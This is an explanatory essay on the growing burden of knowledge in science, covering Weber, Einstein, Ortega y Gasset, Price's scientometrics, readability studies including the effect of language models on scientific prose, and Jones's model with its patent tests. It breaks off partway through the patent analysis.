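# The burden of knowledge and the widening gap between frontier science and lay understanding

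## The idea of a growing burden of knowledge before it was measured

The burden of knowledge is the amount a newcomer must learn before they can contribute to a field. In science that amount seems bound to rise, because each generation of researchers has to absorb the discoveries of the last before making its own, and the years a person can spend studying do not grow nearly as fast as discoveries accumulate. The economist Benjamin Jones turned this reasoning into a formal model in 2005, but scientists and philosophers had complained about the problem for decades before anyone had the data to check it.

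If the reasoning holds, scientists should make their main contributions later in life, know a smaller part of their subject, or rely more on colleagues who know the rest. Many people also believe that the growth of knowledge has made science too hard for ordinary readers to understand, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

Every field has a knowledge frontier, the point beyond which nothing is yet known. The depth of knowledge in an area is how much a person must learn to reach its frontier. Frontiers move over time. Calculus was new when Newton and Leibniz developed it in the seventeenth century, and first-year mathematics students now spend much of their time on it. Breadth of expertise is how wide a range of areas one person has learned to the frontier. If depth grows, there is more to learn in each area, so breadth must fall unless people study longer or learn faster.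 Specialization is a fall in breadth of expertise from one generation of researchers to the next.

The problem arises because people cannot inherit knowledge the way they inherit money or machines. Someone who inherits a textile mill can run the looms without having built them, but a mathematician's daughter still has to learn algebra from the beginning. In *The World As I See It*, a collection of his addresses and letters, Einstein tells a group of schoolchildren that what they learn in class is an inheritance from many generations, which they should receive, add to and hand on. Receiving it is the hard part, and each person has to repeat that work.

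The burden on a newcomer can grow more slowly than the total stock of knowledge, and in principle can shrink, for two reasons. Some knowledge is built into instruments, so a chemist can use a mass spectrometer without being able to design one. New knowledge also sometimes makes old knowledge unnecessary or quicker to learn, an effect known as simplification.

### Three gaps

Complaints about the growth of science tend to conflate three gaps. The first is between a newcomer and the frontier, and its natural measure is training time. The second is between specialists in different fields, such as a geneticist and a particle physicist, who have each reached a frontier but cannot read each other's papers. This gap could widen without any increase in training time, if fields split and their vocabularies drifted apart. The third is between scientists and the public, and it depends on how far scientific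 ideas are from common sense, meaning the untaught ideas about objects, living things and minds that people use every day.

Conceptual distance is the number of new concepts, each building on earlier ones, that separate an idea from common sense. It can stay the same while the amount to learn grows. Entomologists have described several hundred thousand species of beetle and describe more every year. Learning them all would take longer each year, but the new species are no further from the everyday idea of an insect than the earlier ones.

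A theory can also add little to the volume of a science and still require students to rethink basic concepts. Special relativity, in 1905, added little to the volume of physics. Its basic algebra is taught in school, and it let physicists drop the ether, the medium they had thought light traveled through. But a student of the theory has to accept that light has the same speed for every observer. This implies that two observers in relative motion can disagree, both correctly, about whether two events happened at the same time, which in turn implies that they will disagree about lengths and durations. Each step depends on the one before, and none fits the idea of time that people have before they are taught the theory. Learning that replaces or reorganizes concepts, instead of adding facts under existing ones, is called conceptual change. The historian Thomas Kuhn put a similar idea at the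 center of his account of scientific revolutions.

### Weber, Einstein and Ortega y Gasset

In *Science as a Vocation*, a Munich lecture published in 1919, the German sociologist Max Weber (1917) said that science had become more specialized than ever before and would remain so. He thought a researcher could feel, perhaps once in a lifetime, that he had accomplished something lasting only if he kept strictly to his specialty. Weber's ideal scholar puts on blinders and believes that the fate of his soul depends on getting one conjecture right at one point in one manuscript. A scholar who strayed into a neighboring discipline could at best give its experts a useful question they might have missed, and his own work would remain "highly imperfect". Weber counted sociologists among those who have to stray.

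Weber's reason for specializing was that concentrated work produces results that endure. He did not argue that researchers had specialized because there was too much to learn, and he offered no figures. His reason would favor narrow careers even if scientific knowledge had stopped growing, so evidence that careers have narrowed does not by itself show that the burden of knowledge has risen.

Einstein supplied the missing cause of specialization in 1932, in a tribute to Arnold Berliner, the editor of *Die Naturwissenschaften*, on Berliner's seventieth birthday. Einstein wrote that the range of established fact had expanded enormously and theory had become deeper in every department of science, while "the assimilative power of the human intellect is and remains strictly limited". Each investigator therefore had to work on a smaller and smaller section of the whole. This is nearly the modern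 burden-of-knowledge argument. Einstein disliked the consequences: even a rough grasp of science in general was becoming hard to keep up to date, which he compared to the Tower of Babel, and specialization threatened to take away the investigator's broad horizon and "degrade him to the level of a mechanic". *The Specialization of Scientists*, by the economists Borjas and Doran, sets this passage beside Weber's to show how little agreement there was on whether specialization had made science better or worse.

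Einstein relied on his own experience and appealed to that of his colleagues, saying that every serious scientific worker was painfully aware of the problem. His argument is also incomplete, because a fixed capacity to learn forces people to specialize more narrowly only if new knowledge increases the time it takes to reach the frontier, and good theory or good teaching can shorten that time. Einstein gives a small example in the tribute itself, quoting a medical student who doubted he could have got a clear idea of modern physics in the time he had without Berliner's textbook.

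Berliner meant his journal to narrow the gap between specialists. He thought popular magazines already served the layman well enough, but working scientists had nowhere to follow developments outside their own fields. He struggled to get them to write for one another, and described a scientific author as a cross between a mimosa and a porcupine. In another address, to a Dr. Solf of Lessing College, Einstein blamed specialization for an ever-widening gulf between scientists and the public as well.

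The growing burden of knowledge and the widening gap between frontier science and lay understanding probably don't have a single cause. The introduction to *The World As I See It* repeats a story in which an American newspaperman asked Einstein to define relativity in one sentence, and Einstein replied that a short definition would take three days. Relativity baffled the newspaper's readers because of its concepts, and physicists with broader knowledge would have found it no easier to put into a sentence.

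The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset had published a harsher account, *The Revolt of the Masses*, in 1930. He argued that science as a whole cannot be specialized, but that scientists must specialize for it to progress, and that each generation of them had lost more contact with the other branches. In his account, the people who led intellectual life at the start of the nineteenth century still had encyclopedic interests, but general culture began to decline in the next generation. By 1890 a third generation was in charge, and its typical member knew only one science, and within it only the part he researched. Ortega called this person a learned ignoramus, someone who approaches politics, art and the other sciences with no more knowledge than anyone else but with all the confidence of an expert.

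Ortega y Gasset explained specialization differently from Einstein, who thought scientists narrowed because they could not take in any more. Ortega thought the methods of experimental science were so solid and exact that an investigator could work them like a machine, shut himself inside one small section, and get plentiful results without a rigorous idea of what they meant. In his view, this was how "astoundingly mediocre" men had come to do much of the work of science. On his account, good methods let scientists succeed while knowing less, so a specialist's training might even get shorter.

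Ortega did see a growing burden for the rare person who tries to unify a science. He wrote that Newton could found his system of physics without knowing much philosophy, whereas Einstein first had to immerse himself in Kant and Mach, and that the next synthesis would have to cover still more ground. Two physicists are weak evidence of a trend. Ortega thought a history of how the physical and biological sciences had narrowed from generation to generation would be very interesting, but he didn't write one himself.

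### Price's counts

Derek de Solla Price, a British-born physicist who became a historian of science, was the first person to measure the growth of science at length. *The father of scientometrics* (Marchant, 2010) traces this work to the late 1940s, when Price was teaching in Singapore. He took home a full set of the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society*, which starts in 1665, and read it in bed. He stacked the finished volumes by date along the wall. Each stack covered the same number of decades and was twice as tall as the one before.

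A doubling in equal intervals is exponential growth, and Price went looking for it elsewhere. Price (1951), in *Quantitative Measures of the Development of Science*, compared a wide field with a narrow one. For the wide field he used the running total of entries in *Physics Abstracts* from 1900, which grew exponentially between the two world wars. For the narrow one he used papers on determinants and matrices, a branch of algebra with a good bibliography reaching back to 1693. Up to 1880 their total followed the curve

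N = e^(n/17)

where N is the number of papers and n the number of years since 1760. The doubling time is 17 × ln 2, or 11.8 years. After about 1880 the curve straightened, and mathematicians added papers on the subject at a roughly constant rate.

Price attributed the bend to researchers moving on to other fields. While a field is unexplored, each discovery draws in more people. Once the research front has moved elsewhere, a steady group stays behind to consolidate. This matters for the burden of knowledge because science as a whole can keep doubling by opening new fields. The total number of papers could then grow very fast without the depth of knowledge in any one field growing at that pace.

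Price later broadened his counts in *Science Since Babylon* (1961), where he found that the number of new journals doubled every fifteen years, or grew tenfold every fifty, according to Infostory's *The Birth and Growth of Scientific Journals* (2013). Gastfriend's *90% of All the Scientists That Ever Lived Are Alive Today* traces the well-known statistic in its title to the same book. If the number of scientists grows tenfold in fifty years, about nine in ten of all scientists to date entered the profession within the last fifty, and most of them are still living.

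Price (1965), in *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*, estimated that science had grown a little under a million-fold since Newton's time. He proposed that the literature grows by about one-twelfth, or 8 percent, a year because the average paper receives about one citation a year and each new paper cites about twelve earlier ones.

Price knew that such growth could not last. In 1963 he wrote that if it did, there would be "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog" (quoted in Pendlebury, *Science's Go-Go Growth*). By 1965 he thought that growth in the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries had been falling behind the old rate since about 1950 and would virtually break down 30 to 45 years after 1950, though he expected developing countries to keep the world total doubling. Baker, Powell and colleagues report in *The Scientization of Science 1900–2020*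 (2025) that the "scientific doomsday" he foresaw has not come. In *Scientists around the world report millions of new discoveries every year* (2024), Baker and Powell estimate that the number of articles has grown by 8 to 9 percent a year since 1980, doubling every eight or nine years.

The growth is well established, but its implications for a newcomer are much less clear, and Price himself gave several of the reasons for doubt. In 1951 he warned that it is easier to make a measurement than to find out what one has measured. He had given every paper equal weight, and he noted that textbooks consolidate earlier work, so a student who learns from one can skip most of the papers behind it.

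In 1965, Price estimated that in a country with a million publishing scientists, about a thousand would write half of the literature and probably 70 to 80 percent of the important work. He also found that authors at the research front mostly cited work only a few years old and formed clusters of about a hundred people. He conjectured that the logarithm of the number of authors or journals measures a field's stature better than the number itself. By that measure, a field that grows exponentially gains the same amount of stature in each period.

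Price also found that the numbers of papers and scientists grew at similar rates, so the number of papers per scientist stayed roughly constant. A larger profession can divide a larger literature among its members. Whether each scientist then has more to learn, or only covers a smaller share of the whole, depends on how much of the old work a person needs to know to do something new. That cannot be determined by counting papers. It requires records of how old individual scientists were when they first contributed and how many fields they worked in. When Borjas and Doran assembled such records for mathematicians, some eighty years after Einstein's tribute, they still described the available evidence for narrowing as "indirect and anecdotal".

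## How scientific prose moved away from ordinary language, 1992 to 2026

About thirty years after Price counted how much scientists wrote, the sociologist Donald Hayes measured how hard their writing had become. In *The growing inaccessibility of science*, Hayes (1992) scored texts for lexical difficulty by comparing their use of rare words with that of newspapers. Newspapers score about 0, texts with rarer words score higher, and everyday conversation scores lower.

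Hayes scored the difficulty of the prose in *Nature*, *Science* and other journals across more than a century of issues and found that it had risen well above that of newspapers. He attributed part of the rise to editorial policy. The founders of *Nature* wanted it to bring scientific results to the general public as well as to scientists. If later editors choose to serve specialists instead, the journal's score rises even if the science has become no harder.

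*Nature* introduced Hayes's article by calling the growing difficulty of science for nonspecialists "a truth universally acknowledged", and offered his scores as a measure of its extent. But the scores measure vocabulary, and researchers have much weaker evidence on whether readers understand less.

### How a readability score works

Later researchers have mostly used readability scores, which estimate how hard a text is from the length of its words and sentences or from the rarity of its words. The best known is Flesch Reading Ease, which Rudolf Flesch published in 1948:

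score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

A higher score means an easier text. A score of 100 is meant to match the reading level of a child of ten or eleven, and college graduates should be able to follow text that scores between 0 and 30. The scale has no lower limit, so a text with enough long words scores below zero.

The sentence "Light has the same speed for all who measure it" has ten words and eleven syllables, so its Flesch reading-ease score is 206.835 − 10.15 − 93.06, or 103.6. According to the formula, a ten-year-old could read it. It is also the premise of special relativity that forces students to give up their everyday idea of time.

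The formula is much more sensitive to word length than to sentence length. One extra syllable in every ten words lowers the score by 8.5 points, and a writer would have to shorten the average sentence by about eight words to offset that.

### The decline before language models

Plavén-Sigray and colleagues (2017), in *The readability of scientific texts is decreasing over time*, applied the Flesch readability formula to 709,577 abstracts published between 1881 and 2015 in 123 highly cited journals, most of them in the biomedical and life sciences. The share of abstracts scoring below zero rose from 14 percent in 1960 to 22 percent in 2015. The average score fell by about a fifth of a point a year, and only two of the journals became clearly easier to read. The team found the same trend with a second formula, New Dale-Chall, which replaces syllable counts with the percentage of words missing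 from a list of about 3,000 common ones.

Scientific abstracts have become longer as well as denser, so a loss of space does not explain the density. *The growth of acronyms in the scientific literature* (Barnett and Doubleday, 2020) reports that the average abstract grew from 128 words in 1962 to 220 in 2019, and the average title from 9.0 words in 1950 to 14.6 in 2019, even though many journals limit the length of both.

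Abstracts are usually harder to read than the papers they summarize, so a trend in abstracts might not extend to whole papers. Plavén-Sigray and colleagues compared abstracts with full texts in 143,957 articles from six other journals and found that papers with harder abstracts tended to have harder full texts (a correlation of 0.60). But none of the six journals was old enough to show a long trend.

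Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, scored the full text of 14,262 papers published between 1982 and 2026 at CHI, the largest conference on how people use computers. Reading ease fell over that period, and in 2022 the typical paper entered the "very difficult" band of the Flesch scale. Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, found a similar decline in abstracts at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, where the average score fell from about 24 in 1987 to about 13 in 2024. Acronyms in NeurIPS titles became ten times as common over the same years, and about 89 percent of the field's acronyms appeared fewer than ten times.

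Plavén-Sigray and colleagues first considered whether scores fell because research teams had grown, since a paper with many authors might be worse written. Abstracts with more authors did score lower. But scores also fell over time among papers with the same number of authors, so larger teams could not account for the trend.

Their other possible explanation was a general scientific jargon. They took 12,000 abstracts from six decades and listed the 2,949 most frequent words that were missing from the Dale-Chall list. Then they removed subject-specific words, such as "tumor", and words that a major discovery might have spread, such as "gene". That left 2,138 words that scientists use on any subject, including "moreover", "furthermore" and "novel". The share of these words in abstracts rose steadily.

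A growing stock of knowledge could explain why abstracts contain more names of genes and proteins, but not why they use the word "furthermore" more often. Plavén-Sigray and colleagues concluded that general jargon accounts for part of the decline in readability but did not say how much, so new knowledge may well account for some of the rest.

Kosch and colleagues also found a change in style that doesn't depend on subject. They trained a statistical classifier on how often 157 function words, such as "the" and "of", appeared in CHI papers, and it could distinguish recent papers from older ones. However, only a few features shifted, and the overall profile of function words barely changed.

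### What language models changed

ChatGPT, the first widely used chatbot built on a large language model, came out in November 2022, and scientists soon began using such models to draft, translate and polish their papers. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 21.36 million abstracts published between 2020 and 2024. In 2024 the vocabulary became sharply harder, with longer words and more nouns and adjectives, while the sentences became simpler, with shorter clauses and fewer subordinate ones. The same shift appeared in all 26 subfields.

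The move away from ordinary language continued older trends. Lin and colleagues found that the vocabulary in abstracts from *Nature*, *Science* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* had been getting harder since 1950, while sentence structure grew more elaborate until 1998 and then slowly became simpler. They also compared abstracts with summaries of *New York Times* articles and posts on Reddit, and found that the gap in vocabulary widened in 2024.

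To test whether language models write this way, Lin and colleagues had ChatGPT polish 1,000 abstracts that Chinese researchers had published in 2020. The polished versions had harder words and simpler sentences, and three other models made the same changes. The shift of 2024 was also larger among authors with Chinese names at Chinese institutions than among authors with English names at American and British ones. This is consistent with second-language writers using the models more, although the team could not observe who had used one.

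Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, a study from October 2026, looked at timing month by month. They took 638,937 abstracts of preprints, papers that authors post before peer review, in artificial intelligence, statistics, quantitative biology and medicine. For each feature of the prose they fitted the line

y = β₀ + β₁t + β₂I + β₃T + error

where y is the average value of the feature in month t, I is 0 before November 2022 and 1 from then on, and T is the number of months since November 2022. The coefficient β₁ is the old trend, β₂ is any sudden jump, and β₃ is the change in the trend. This separates a new development from a drift that was already under way, which a simple comparison of averages before and after 2022 would not do.

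The trend toward harder prose steepened in all four fields. On the Flesch-Kincaid scale, which uses the same measures as Reading Ease but expresses difficulty in American school grades, the extra increase was about half a grade a year in artificial intelligence and quantitative biology, a third of a grade in statistics and a sixth in medicine. Longer words accounted for 80 to 94 percent of the change in the first three fields and 54 percent in medicine. Sentence length contributed little, and in medicine it moved the other way. The formulas weight word length so heavily that simpler sentences did little to offset the longer words.

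Hubarava and Ineichen do not claim that language models caused the change. Machine translation, new editorial practices and fashion could all have contributed. The polishing experiment makes the models a likely cause of much of it, but Kosch and colleagues dated the turn toward longer words at CHI to the early 2020s, before researchers could have used the models to write their papers. They think the models sped up an older drift.

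In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked 14,484 common English words across 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025. After 2022, the use of 796 words surged, including "underscore" and "establish", while 199 declined, including "good" and "happen". Another 71, including "delve", rose and then fell back. These roughly one thousand words are a small share of the tens of millions used in the literature, and most other trends continued without a break.

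These results are easier to reconcile than the titles suggest. Lin and colleagues studied abstracts, where the surging words are about twice as common as in the body of a paper. Bekkerman and colleagues did not measure word length, but they found that the density of scientific terms (the share of a paper's distinct words that are technical) had been rising in all five disciplines they covered since well before ChatGPT. New knowledge is a more plausible explanation for that rise than for the spread of "moreover".

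Language models have also weakened whatever link there was between difficult prose and substantial work, so a low readability score in a recent paper is poor evidence of deep ideas. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, scored preprints with the Flesch formula and used a statistical detector to identify those probably written with a model's help. These manuscripts were harder to read than the others. Harder prose went with a better chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue among unassisted manuscripts, but a worse chance among assisted ones.

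### Words and ideas

Readability formulas don't measure how difficult ideas are. "Beetles frequently inhabit decaying vegetation" and "Beetles often live in rotting plants" mean the same thing, but the first has a Flesch score of −52 and the second 74, where lower scores indicate harder text. Both score as harder than the sentence about the speed of light. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) reports a related objection, that long words and sentences are entirely appropriate in scientific text, so low scores are no cause for concern.

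Readability formulas correlate only weakly with readers' judgments. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025) compared eight formulas with people's ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers. The correlation for Flesch Reading Ease was 0.29, and five of the other formulas had weaker correlations. Readers gave one summary, about a breath test for acute respiratory distress syndrome, 4.05 out of 5 for ease, while most of the formulas placed it at college level or above. The formulas counted the long name of the disease as difficult but did not account for the explanation beside it, that this is a very serious lung disease. The sample was small, with only ten papers behind the 60 summaries, but the example shows how a formula can rate a text as harder than readers find it.

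Language models matched the human ratings better than any formula in that test, with correlations of up to 0.56. Rangarajan and Krishnan then had six models rate the readability of the NeurIPS abstracts. The ratings were about flat from 1987 to 2022 and rose after that, which contradicted the results of every formula. Rangarajan and Krishnan suspect that the models rate the fluent style that models produce more highly. That could explain the rise after 2022, but it is a less convincing explanation for the flat ratings before then.

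Hubarava and Ineichen write that only reader studies can establish whether recent abstracts are harder to understand. Several experiments have tested part of this question by giving people the same content in different words. In a 1994 experiment cited by Plavén-Sigray and colleagues, James Hartley rewrote scientific abstracts to be more readable and found that academics understood the new versions better.

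Ryba, Doubleday and colleagues (2021), in *Better Writing in Scientific Publications Builds Reader Confidence and Understanding*, wrote abstracts on social anxiety, populist politics and solar cells in four styles, ranging from plain, with no acronyms, to dense, with fifteen. They gave the abstracts to 170 third-year science students, who found each step toward density harder to read. The students answered 58 percent of multiple-choice questions correctly with the plainest style, 39 and 41 percent with the two in the middle, and 48 percent with the densest. Plain writing helped overall, but understanding did not fall steadily as density increased.

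Topic affected how hard students found the abstracts more than style did. On a 100-point scale, they rated the plainest style 22 points easier than the densest, but with style held constant, they rated abstracts on solar cells 32 points harder than those on social anxiety. Part of that difference must come from unfamiliar ideas, or at least from unfamiliar terms that remained in every style.

The largest experiment, reported in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025), came from Google. It had 4,563 people read passages from fields in which they had no background. Some read the original, and others read a version simplified by a language model that was instructed to keep all the information. Simplification raised the share of correct answers from 44.3 to 48.2 percent overall, and by 14.6 percentage points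 for biomedical papers. Difficult wording therefore keeps some lay readers from understanding research, particularly in medicine, the field that also supplies most of the long-term evidence of falling readability scores.

The simplified versions often added explanations, for instance that emphysema damages the air sacs in the lungs, so the gain doesn't come only from shorter words. Rewording also closed only a small part of the gap. Even with simpler text, people answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, though Guidroz and colleagues note that paid participants had a reason to hurry, which probably lowered the scores in every group.

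How much rewording helps also depends on what the reader already knows. August, Lo and colleagues (*Know Your Audience*, 2024) ran three experiments with about 200 people each and found that the plainest summaries gave people new to a topic the best reading experience. People who knew the topic gained little from them and skipped more of the text, most often the part about a study's limitations. Readability formulas give a text the same score for every reader, so they don't capture this difference.

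In *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* (2020), Shulman and colleagues report an experiment with 650 people in which jargon made scientific information harder to process even when the text defined the terms. According to Lab Manager's *De-Jargonizing Program Helps Decode Science Speak*, readers need to know about 98 percent of the words in a text to understand it adequately, but jargon makes up 14 percent of the words in academic abstracts and 10 percent in summaries written for the public.

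Researchers cannot rely on people's own reports of whether they have understood. Cruz and Lombrozo's *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* reports nine experiments with 6,698 participants, which found that jargon can make an explanation more satisfying but less comprehensible. Guidroz and colleagues also warn that increased confidence is a poor proxy for increased comprehension.

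None of these experiments compared texts from different decades. If researchers gave lay readers an abstract from 1960 and another from 2015, the science would differ as well as the prose. A better test would be to rewrite the 2015 findings in the style of 1960, keeping every technical term they need. If readers understood the rewritten version much better, style would account for much of the difficulty, but if they understood it no better, the difficulty would come from the terms and the ideas behind them. Readability scores can't be used to separate those two sources.

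## Benjamin Jones's model and its test on patents, 2005 to 2009

Testing for a growing burden of knowledge requires records of people's careers, which readability scores don't provide. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, Jones (2005) modeled how inventors would train and collaborate if the depth of knowledge kept growing, then looked for that behavior in about two million US patents.

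A draft with the same title (Jones 2004) begins with the invention of the microprocessor, around 1970, as told in a history by Michael Malone. Ted Hoff, an Intel engineer, had been using a computer to design circuits and thought its way of handling complex tasks could be the model for a new kind of chip. He developed the idea with Stan Mazor and Masatoshi Shima, each working on a different part of the architecture. But Hoff and Mazor did not know how to turn the architecture into a working chip, or even whether it had flaws, and the project fell behind. Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who knew how to do the next step. Jones credited one person with the inspiration for the microprocessor but all four with its invention.

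The microprocessor illustrates the situation Jones wanted to model, in which someone has an idea that requires more knowledge than they possess and has to find other specialists to supply the rest. One case cannot show a trend, however, and inventors worked in teams long before 1970. Thomas Edison employed machinists, glassblowers and a mathematician in the 1870s.

### The circle of knowledge

Jones pictures all knowledge as a circle. One stretch might be electronics, another biochemistry and another economics. An aspiring inventor picks a point on the circle and learns everything within some distance to its right. That distance, b, is the inventor's breadth of expertise and ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 is the whole circle. The depth of knowledge, D, is the same all the way round, so the inventor learns a total of b × D.

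Learning this much has a cost, E:

E = (bD)^ε

The exponent ε (epsilon) sets how steeply education time rises with the amount learned. If ε is 1, learning twice as much takes twice as long, and if ε is 2, it takes four times as long.

Depth depends on how advanced the economy's technology is:

D = X^δ

X is productivity, the output of a worker who uses the best available technology. The exponent δ (delta) is the percentage by which depth changes when productivity rises by 1 percent. Jones does not assume that δ is positive, because new ideas might replace or simplify old ones.

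### How much inventors choose to learn

Everyone in the model chooses a career at birth. Production workers need no education and earn a wage. Firms pay license fees for every idea still under patent, so if patents last z years, the wage equals productivity z years earlier. Wages therefore rise at the same rate as productivity.

Inventors pay for their education at the start of their lives. After that they have ideas at random moments and license them to firms. The rate at which an inventor adds to the economy's productivity is

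θ = X^χ × L^(−σ) × b^β

where L is the number of people who share the inventor's specialty. The exponent χ (chi) is the effect of existing technology on an inventor's output. It is positive if earlier discoveries make new ones easier, and negative if inventors have already used up the easy ideas. The exponent σ (sigma) is the cost of crowding, since people in the same specialty partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) is the value of breadth. Jones takes it to be positive because someone with broader expertise has more facts, theories and methods to build on.

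Inventors broaden their expertise until a little more breadth would cost as much as it earned. A 1 percent increase in breadth raises lifetime license income by β percent and the cost of education by ε percent, so at the best choice

β × income = ε × E

This means that education takes a fixed share, β/ε, of whatever an inventor earns from licenses. (If β were larger than ε, inventors would simply learn the whole circle.)

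People also move between careers until inventors earn as much as production workers, after the cost of their education. Inventors' incomes therefore grow at the same rate as wages, and so does their spending on education. Each generation seeks more education than the last because education pays more in a richer economy, and would do so even if the depth of knowledge never changed. In this model, then, longer training is not by itself evidence of a growing burden of knowledge.

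The same reasoning implies that inventors should get the same amount of education in every field. Jones gives each field its own circle, with its own depth and supply of good ideas. If a field is easy to learn or rich in ideas, people crowd into it and duplicate one another's work until it pays no better than the others. Because incomes are then equal and a fixed share of income goes to education, inventors in every field learn the same total amount, b × D. In a field twice as deep, they cover half the breadth. This result depends on Jones's assumption that β and ε are the same in every field.

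### When breadth shrinks

Let g be the growth rate of productivity. Spending on education also grows at rate g, and since the cost of education is (bD)^ε, the amount that inventors learn grows at g/ε. Depth grows at δg. Breadth is the amount learned divided by the depth, so its growth rate is

g/ε − δg = −(δ − 1/ε) g

Breadth shrinks only if δ is greater than 1/ε, which means that depth grows faster than the amount people choose to learn. If δ is positive but smaller than 1/ε, newcomers have more to learn before they reach the frontier in any given area, but each generation is still broader than the last.

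Teams grow as each inventor's breadth of expertise, b, shrinks. Each idea in the model requires a breadth of expertise, k, that varies at random. A statistician may be able to develop a new statistical method alone, but an engineer cannot build a space shuttle alone. The number of people needed is k/b, rounded up, so an inventor works alone when k is no larger than b. If each inventor covers a fifth of the circle, an idea that requires half of it takes three people, because 0.5 ÷ 0.2 is 2.5. If each inventor's breadth falls to a tenth of the circle, the same idea takes five.

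Jones assumes that forming a team costs nothing. He notes that if it did, narrow specialists would abandon more of their broad ideas. Specialists might also think of narrower ideas and so need fewer colleagues. In an appendix to the 2005 paper, Jones works through a simple version of this case and finds that teams still grow as long as the average breadth of people's ideas shrinks by a smaller percentage than the breadth of their expertise.

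### The effect on economic growth

Productivity grows in the model because inventors add to it. Its growth rate is the number of inventors multiplied by what each adds in a year, divided by the current level of productivity. For that rate to stay steady, the growth in the number of inventors and the growth in each inventor's output must add up to g. The number of inventors grows with the population, at rate gL. Each inventor's output gains χg from better technology, loses σgL to crowding, and loses β(δ − 1/ε)g to narrower expertise. Adding these up and solving for g gives

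g = (1 − σ) gL ÷ [1 − χ + β(δ − 1/ε)]

Here g is the growth rate of productivity and of income per person, and gL is the growth rate of the population. σ is how much crowding reduces an inventor's output, χ is the effect of existing technology on that output, β is the value of breadth, δ is how strongly depth responds to productivity, and ε is how steeply the effort of learning rises. The formula applies only when the part in square brackets is positive.

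The growing burden of knowledge enters the model through the term β(δ − 1/ε), which is positive and slows growth when breadth is shrinking. If breadth has no value to an inventor (β = 0), specialization does not slow growth.

The table illustrates the size of the effect for three values of δ. In each case, σ, χ and β are all 0.5, ε is 1, and the population grows by 1 percent a year. These shared values keep the arithmetic simple and are not estimates. With them, inventors would spend half of their lifetime license income on education.

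| δ | Growth of productivity per year | Growth of depth per year | Growth of the amount learned per year | Breadth of expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 1% | 2% | doubles in about 69 years |
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | constant |
| 2 | 0.5% | 1% | 0.5% | halves in about 139 years |

With δ = 1, the formula gives annual growth of 0.5% ÷ 0.5, or 1%, and breadth stays constant because δ equals 1/ε. With δ = 2, it gives 0.5% ÷ 1, or 0.5%, and breadth falls by 0.5% a year, halving in ln 2 ÷ 0.005, or about 139 years. After a century, income per person would be about 2.7 times its starting level with δ = 1 and about 1.6 times with δ = 2.

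With the chosen values, depth happens to grow by 1 percent a year in all three economies, so the burden of knowledge increases equally fast in each. But inventors become broader in one, stay the same in another and become narrower in the third, because incomes grow at different rates, and with them the amount of education people seek.

Cutting χ from 0.5 to 0 in the economy with δ = 1 would lower growth to half a percent, as raising δ to 2 does. A lower χ means that existing technology helps inventors less, and a negative χ means that they have "fished out" the best ideas. Statistics on economic growth therefore can't distinguish a growing burden of knowledge from a shortage of good ideas. The two could also operate together, or in opposite directions. Jones (2022) used a simpler form of the model, with ε = 1, in the lecture slides *Human Capital and Innovation* to argue that good ideas could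 be becoming more plentiful without growth speeding up, because each inventor is equipped to pursue a smaller share of them.

Education takes time as well as money, and the 2005 paper includes an extended model in which training lasts α × ln(bD) years, where α is a constant and bD is the amount learned. Each doubling of that amount adds the same number of years. Longer training leaves less of a lifetime for inventing, which slows growth even if breadth stays constant. This version also connects the model to the age at which people start to invent, which Jones could observe.

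### Testing the model on patents

Jones derived six predictions about individual inventors. Over time, inventors should get more education, and if δ is greater than 1/ε, they should also narrow their expertise and form larger teams. At any one time, inventors in different fields should have the same amount of education, but those in fields with deeper knowledge should have narrower expertise and work in larger teams.

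He tested these on a database that Bronwyn Hall, Adam Jaffe and Manuel Trajtenberg had assembled from every US utility patent (the ordinary kind, for inventions) granted between 1963 and 1999. The records for the 2.1 million patents granted from 1975 on include the inventors' names and the earlier patents each patent cites.

Team size was the simplest to measure, because each patent lists its inventors. The average team grew from 1.70 inventors in 1975 to 2.25 at the end of the period. Team size rose by 14 percent a decade overall, 8 percent among foreign patents, and 17 percent among patents by inventors based in the United States, which is the figure Jones emphasizes. Teams grew in all 36 technological categories that Jones compared.

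Teams grew by about 0.4 inventors per patent each decade at US universities and other non-government institutions, but by only 0.05 on patents that inventors had not yet assigned to an employer or anyone else. Independent inventors face the same frontier as everyone else, but they may find it harder to recruit colleagues. The difference may also have arisen because companies and universities changed the way they organize research.

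Breadth of expertise was harder to observe, so Jones used the probability that an inventor's next patent falls in a different technological field from the last, reasoning that a narrower expert is less able to switch. He identified inventors by last name, first name and middle initial, and compared consecutive patents using the patent office's 414 classes. On average, inventors switched fields 53.5 percent of the time, and the rate fell by about a third of a percentage point a year between 1975 and 1993. Jones describes this fall, about 6 percent a decade, as a 6 percent increase in specialization.

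Because the database stops in 1999, it could show a false decline in how often inventors switch fields. Inventors who wait a long time between patents are more likely to switch, and long waits are missing from the last years of the data. Jones therefore counted only pairs of patents in which the second application came within three years of the first and the patent office granted both within three years of application. The decline was about as steep whether he divided technology into 6, 36 or 414 fields, and it appeared in 34 of the 36 fields.

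The more serious limitation is that the measure covers only people who patented alone. Jones excluded teams because the patent office assigns fields to patents, not people, so a chemist who joined a team of electrical engineers would seem to have switched fields without learning any electronics. But this meant inferring specialization from a shrinking and perhaps unusual part of the profession. If people with wide interests increasingly joined teams, the remaining solo inventors would look more specialized on average even if no individual had become more specialized.

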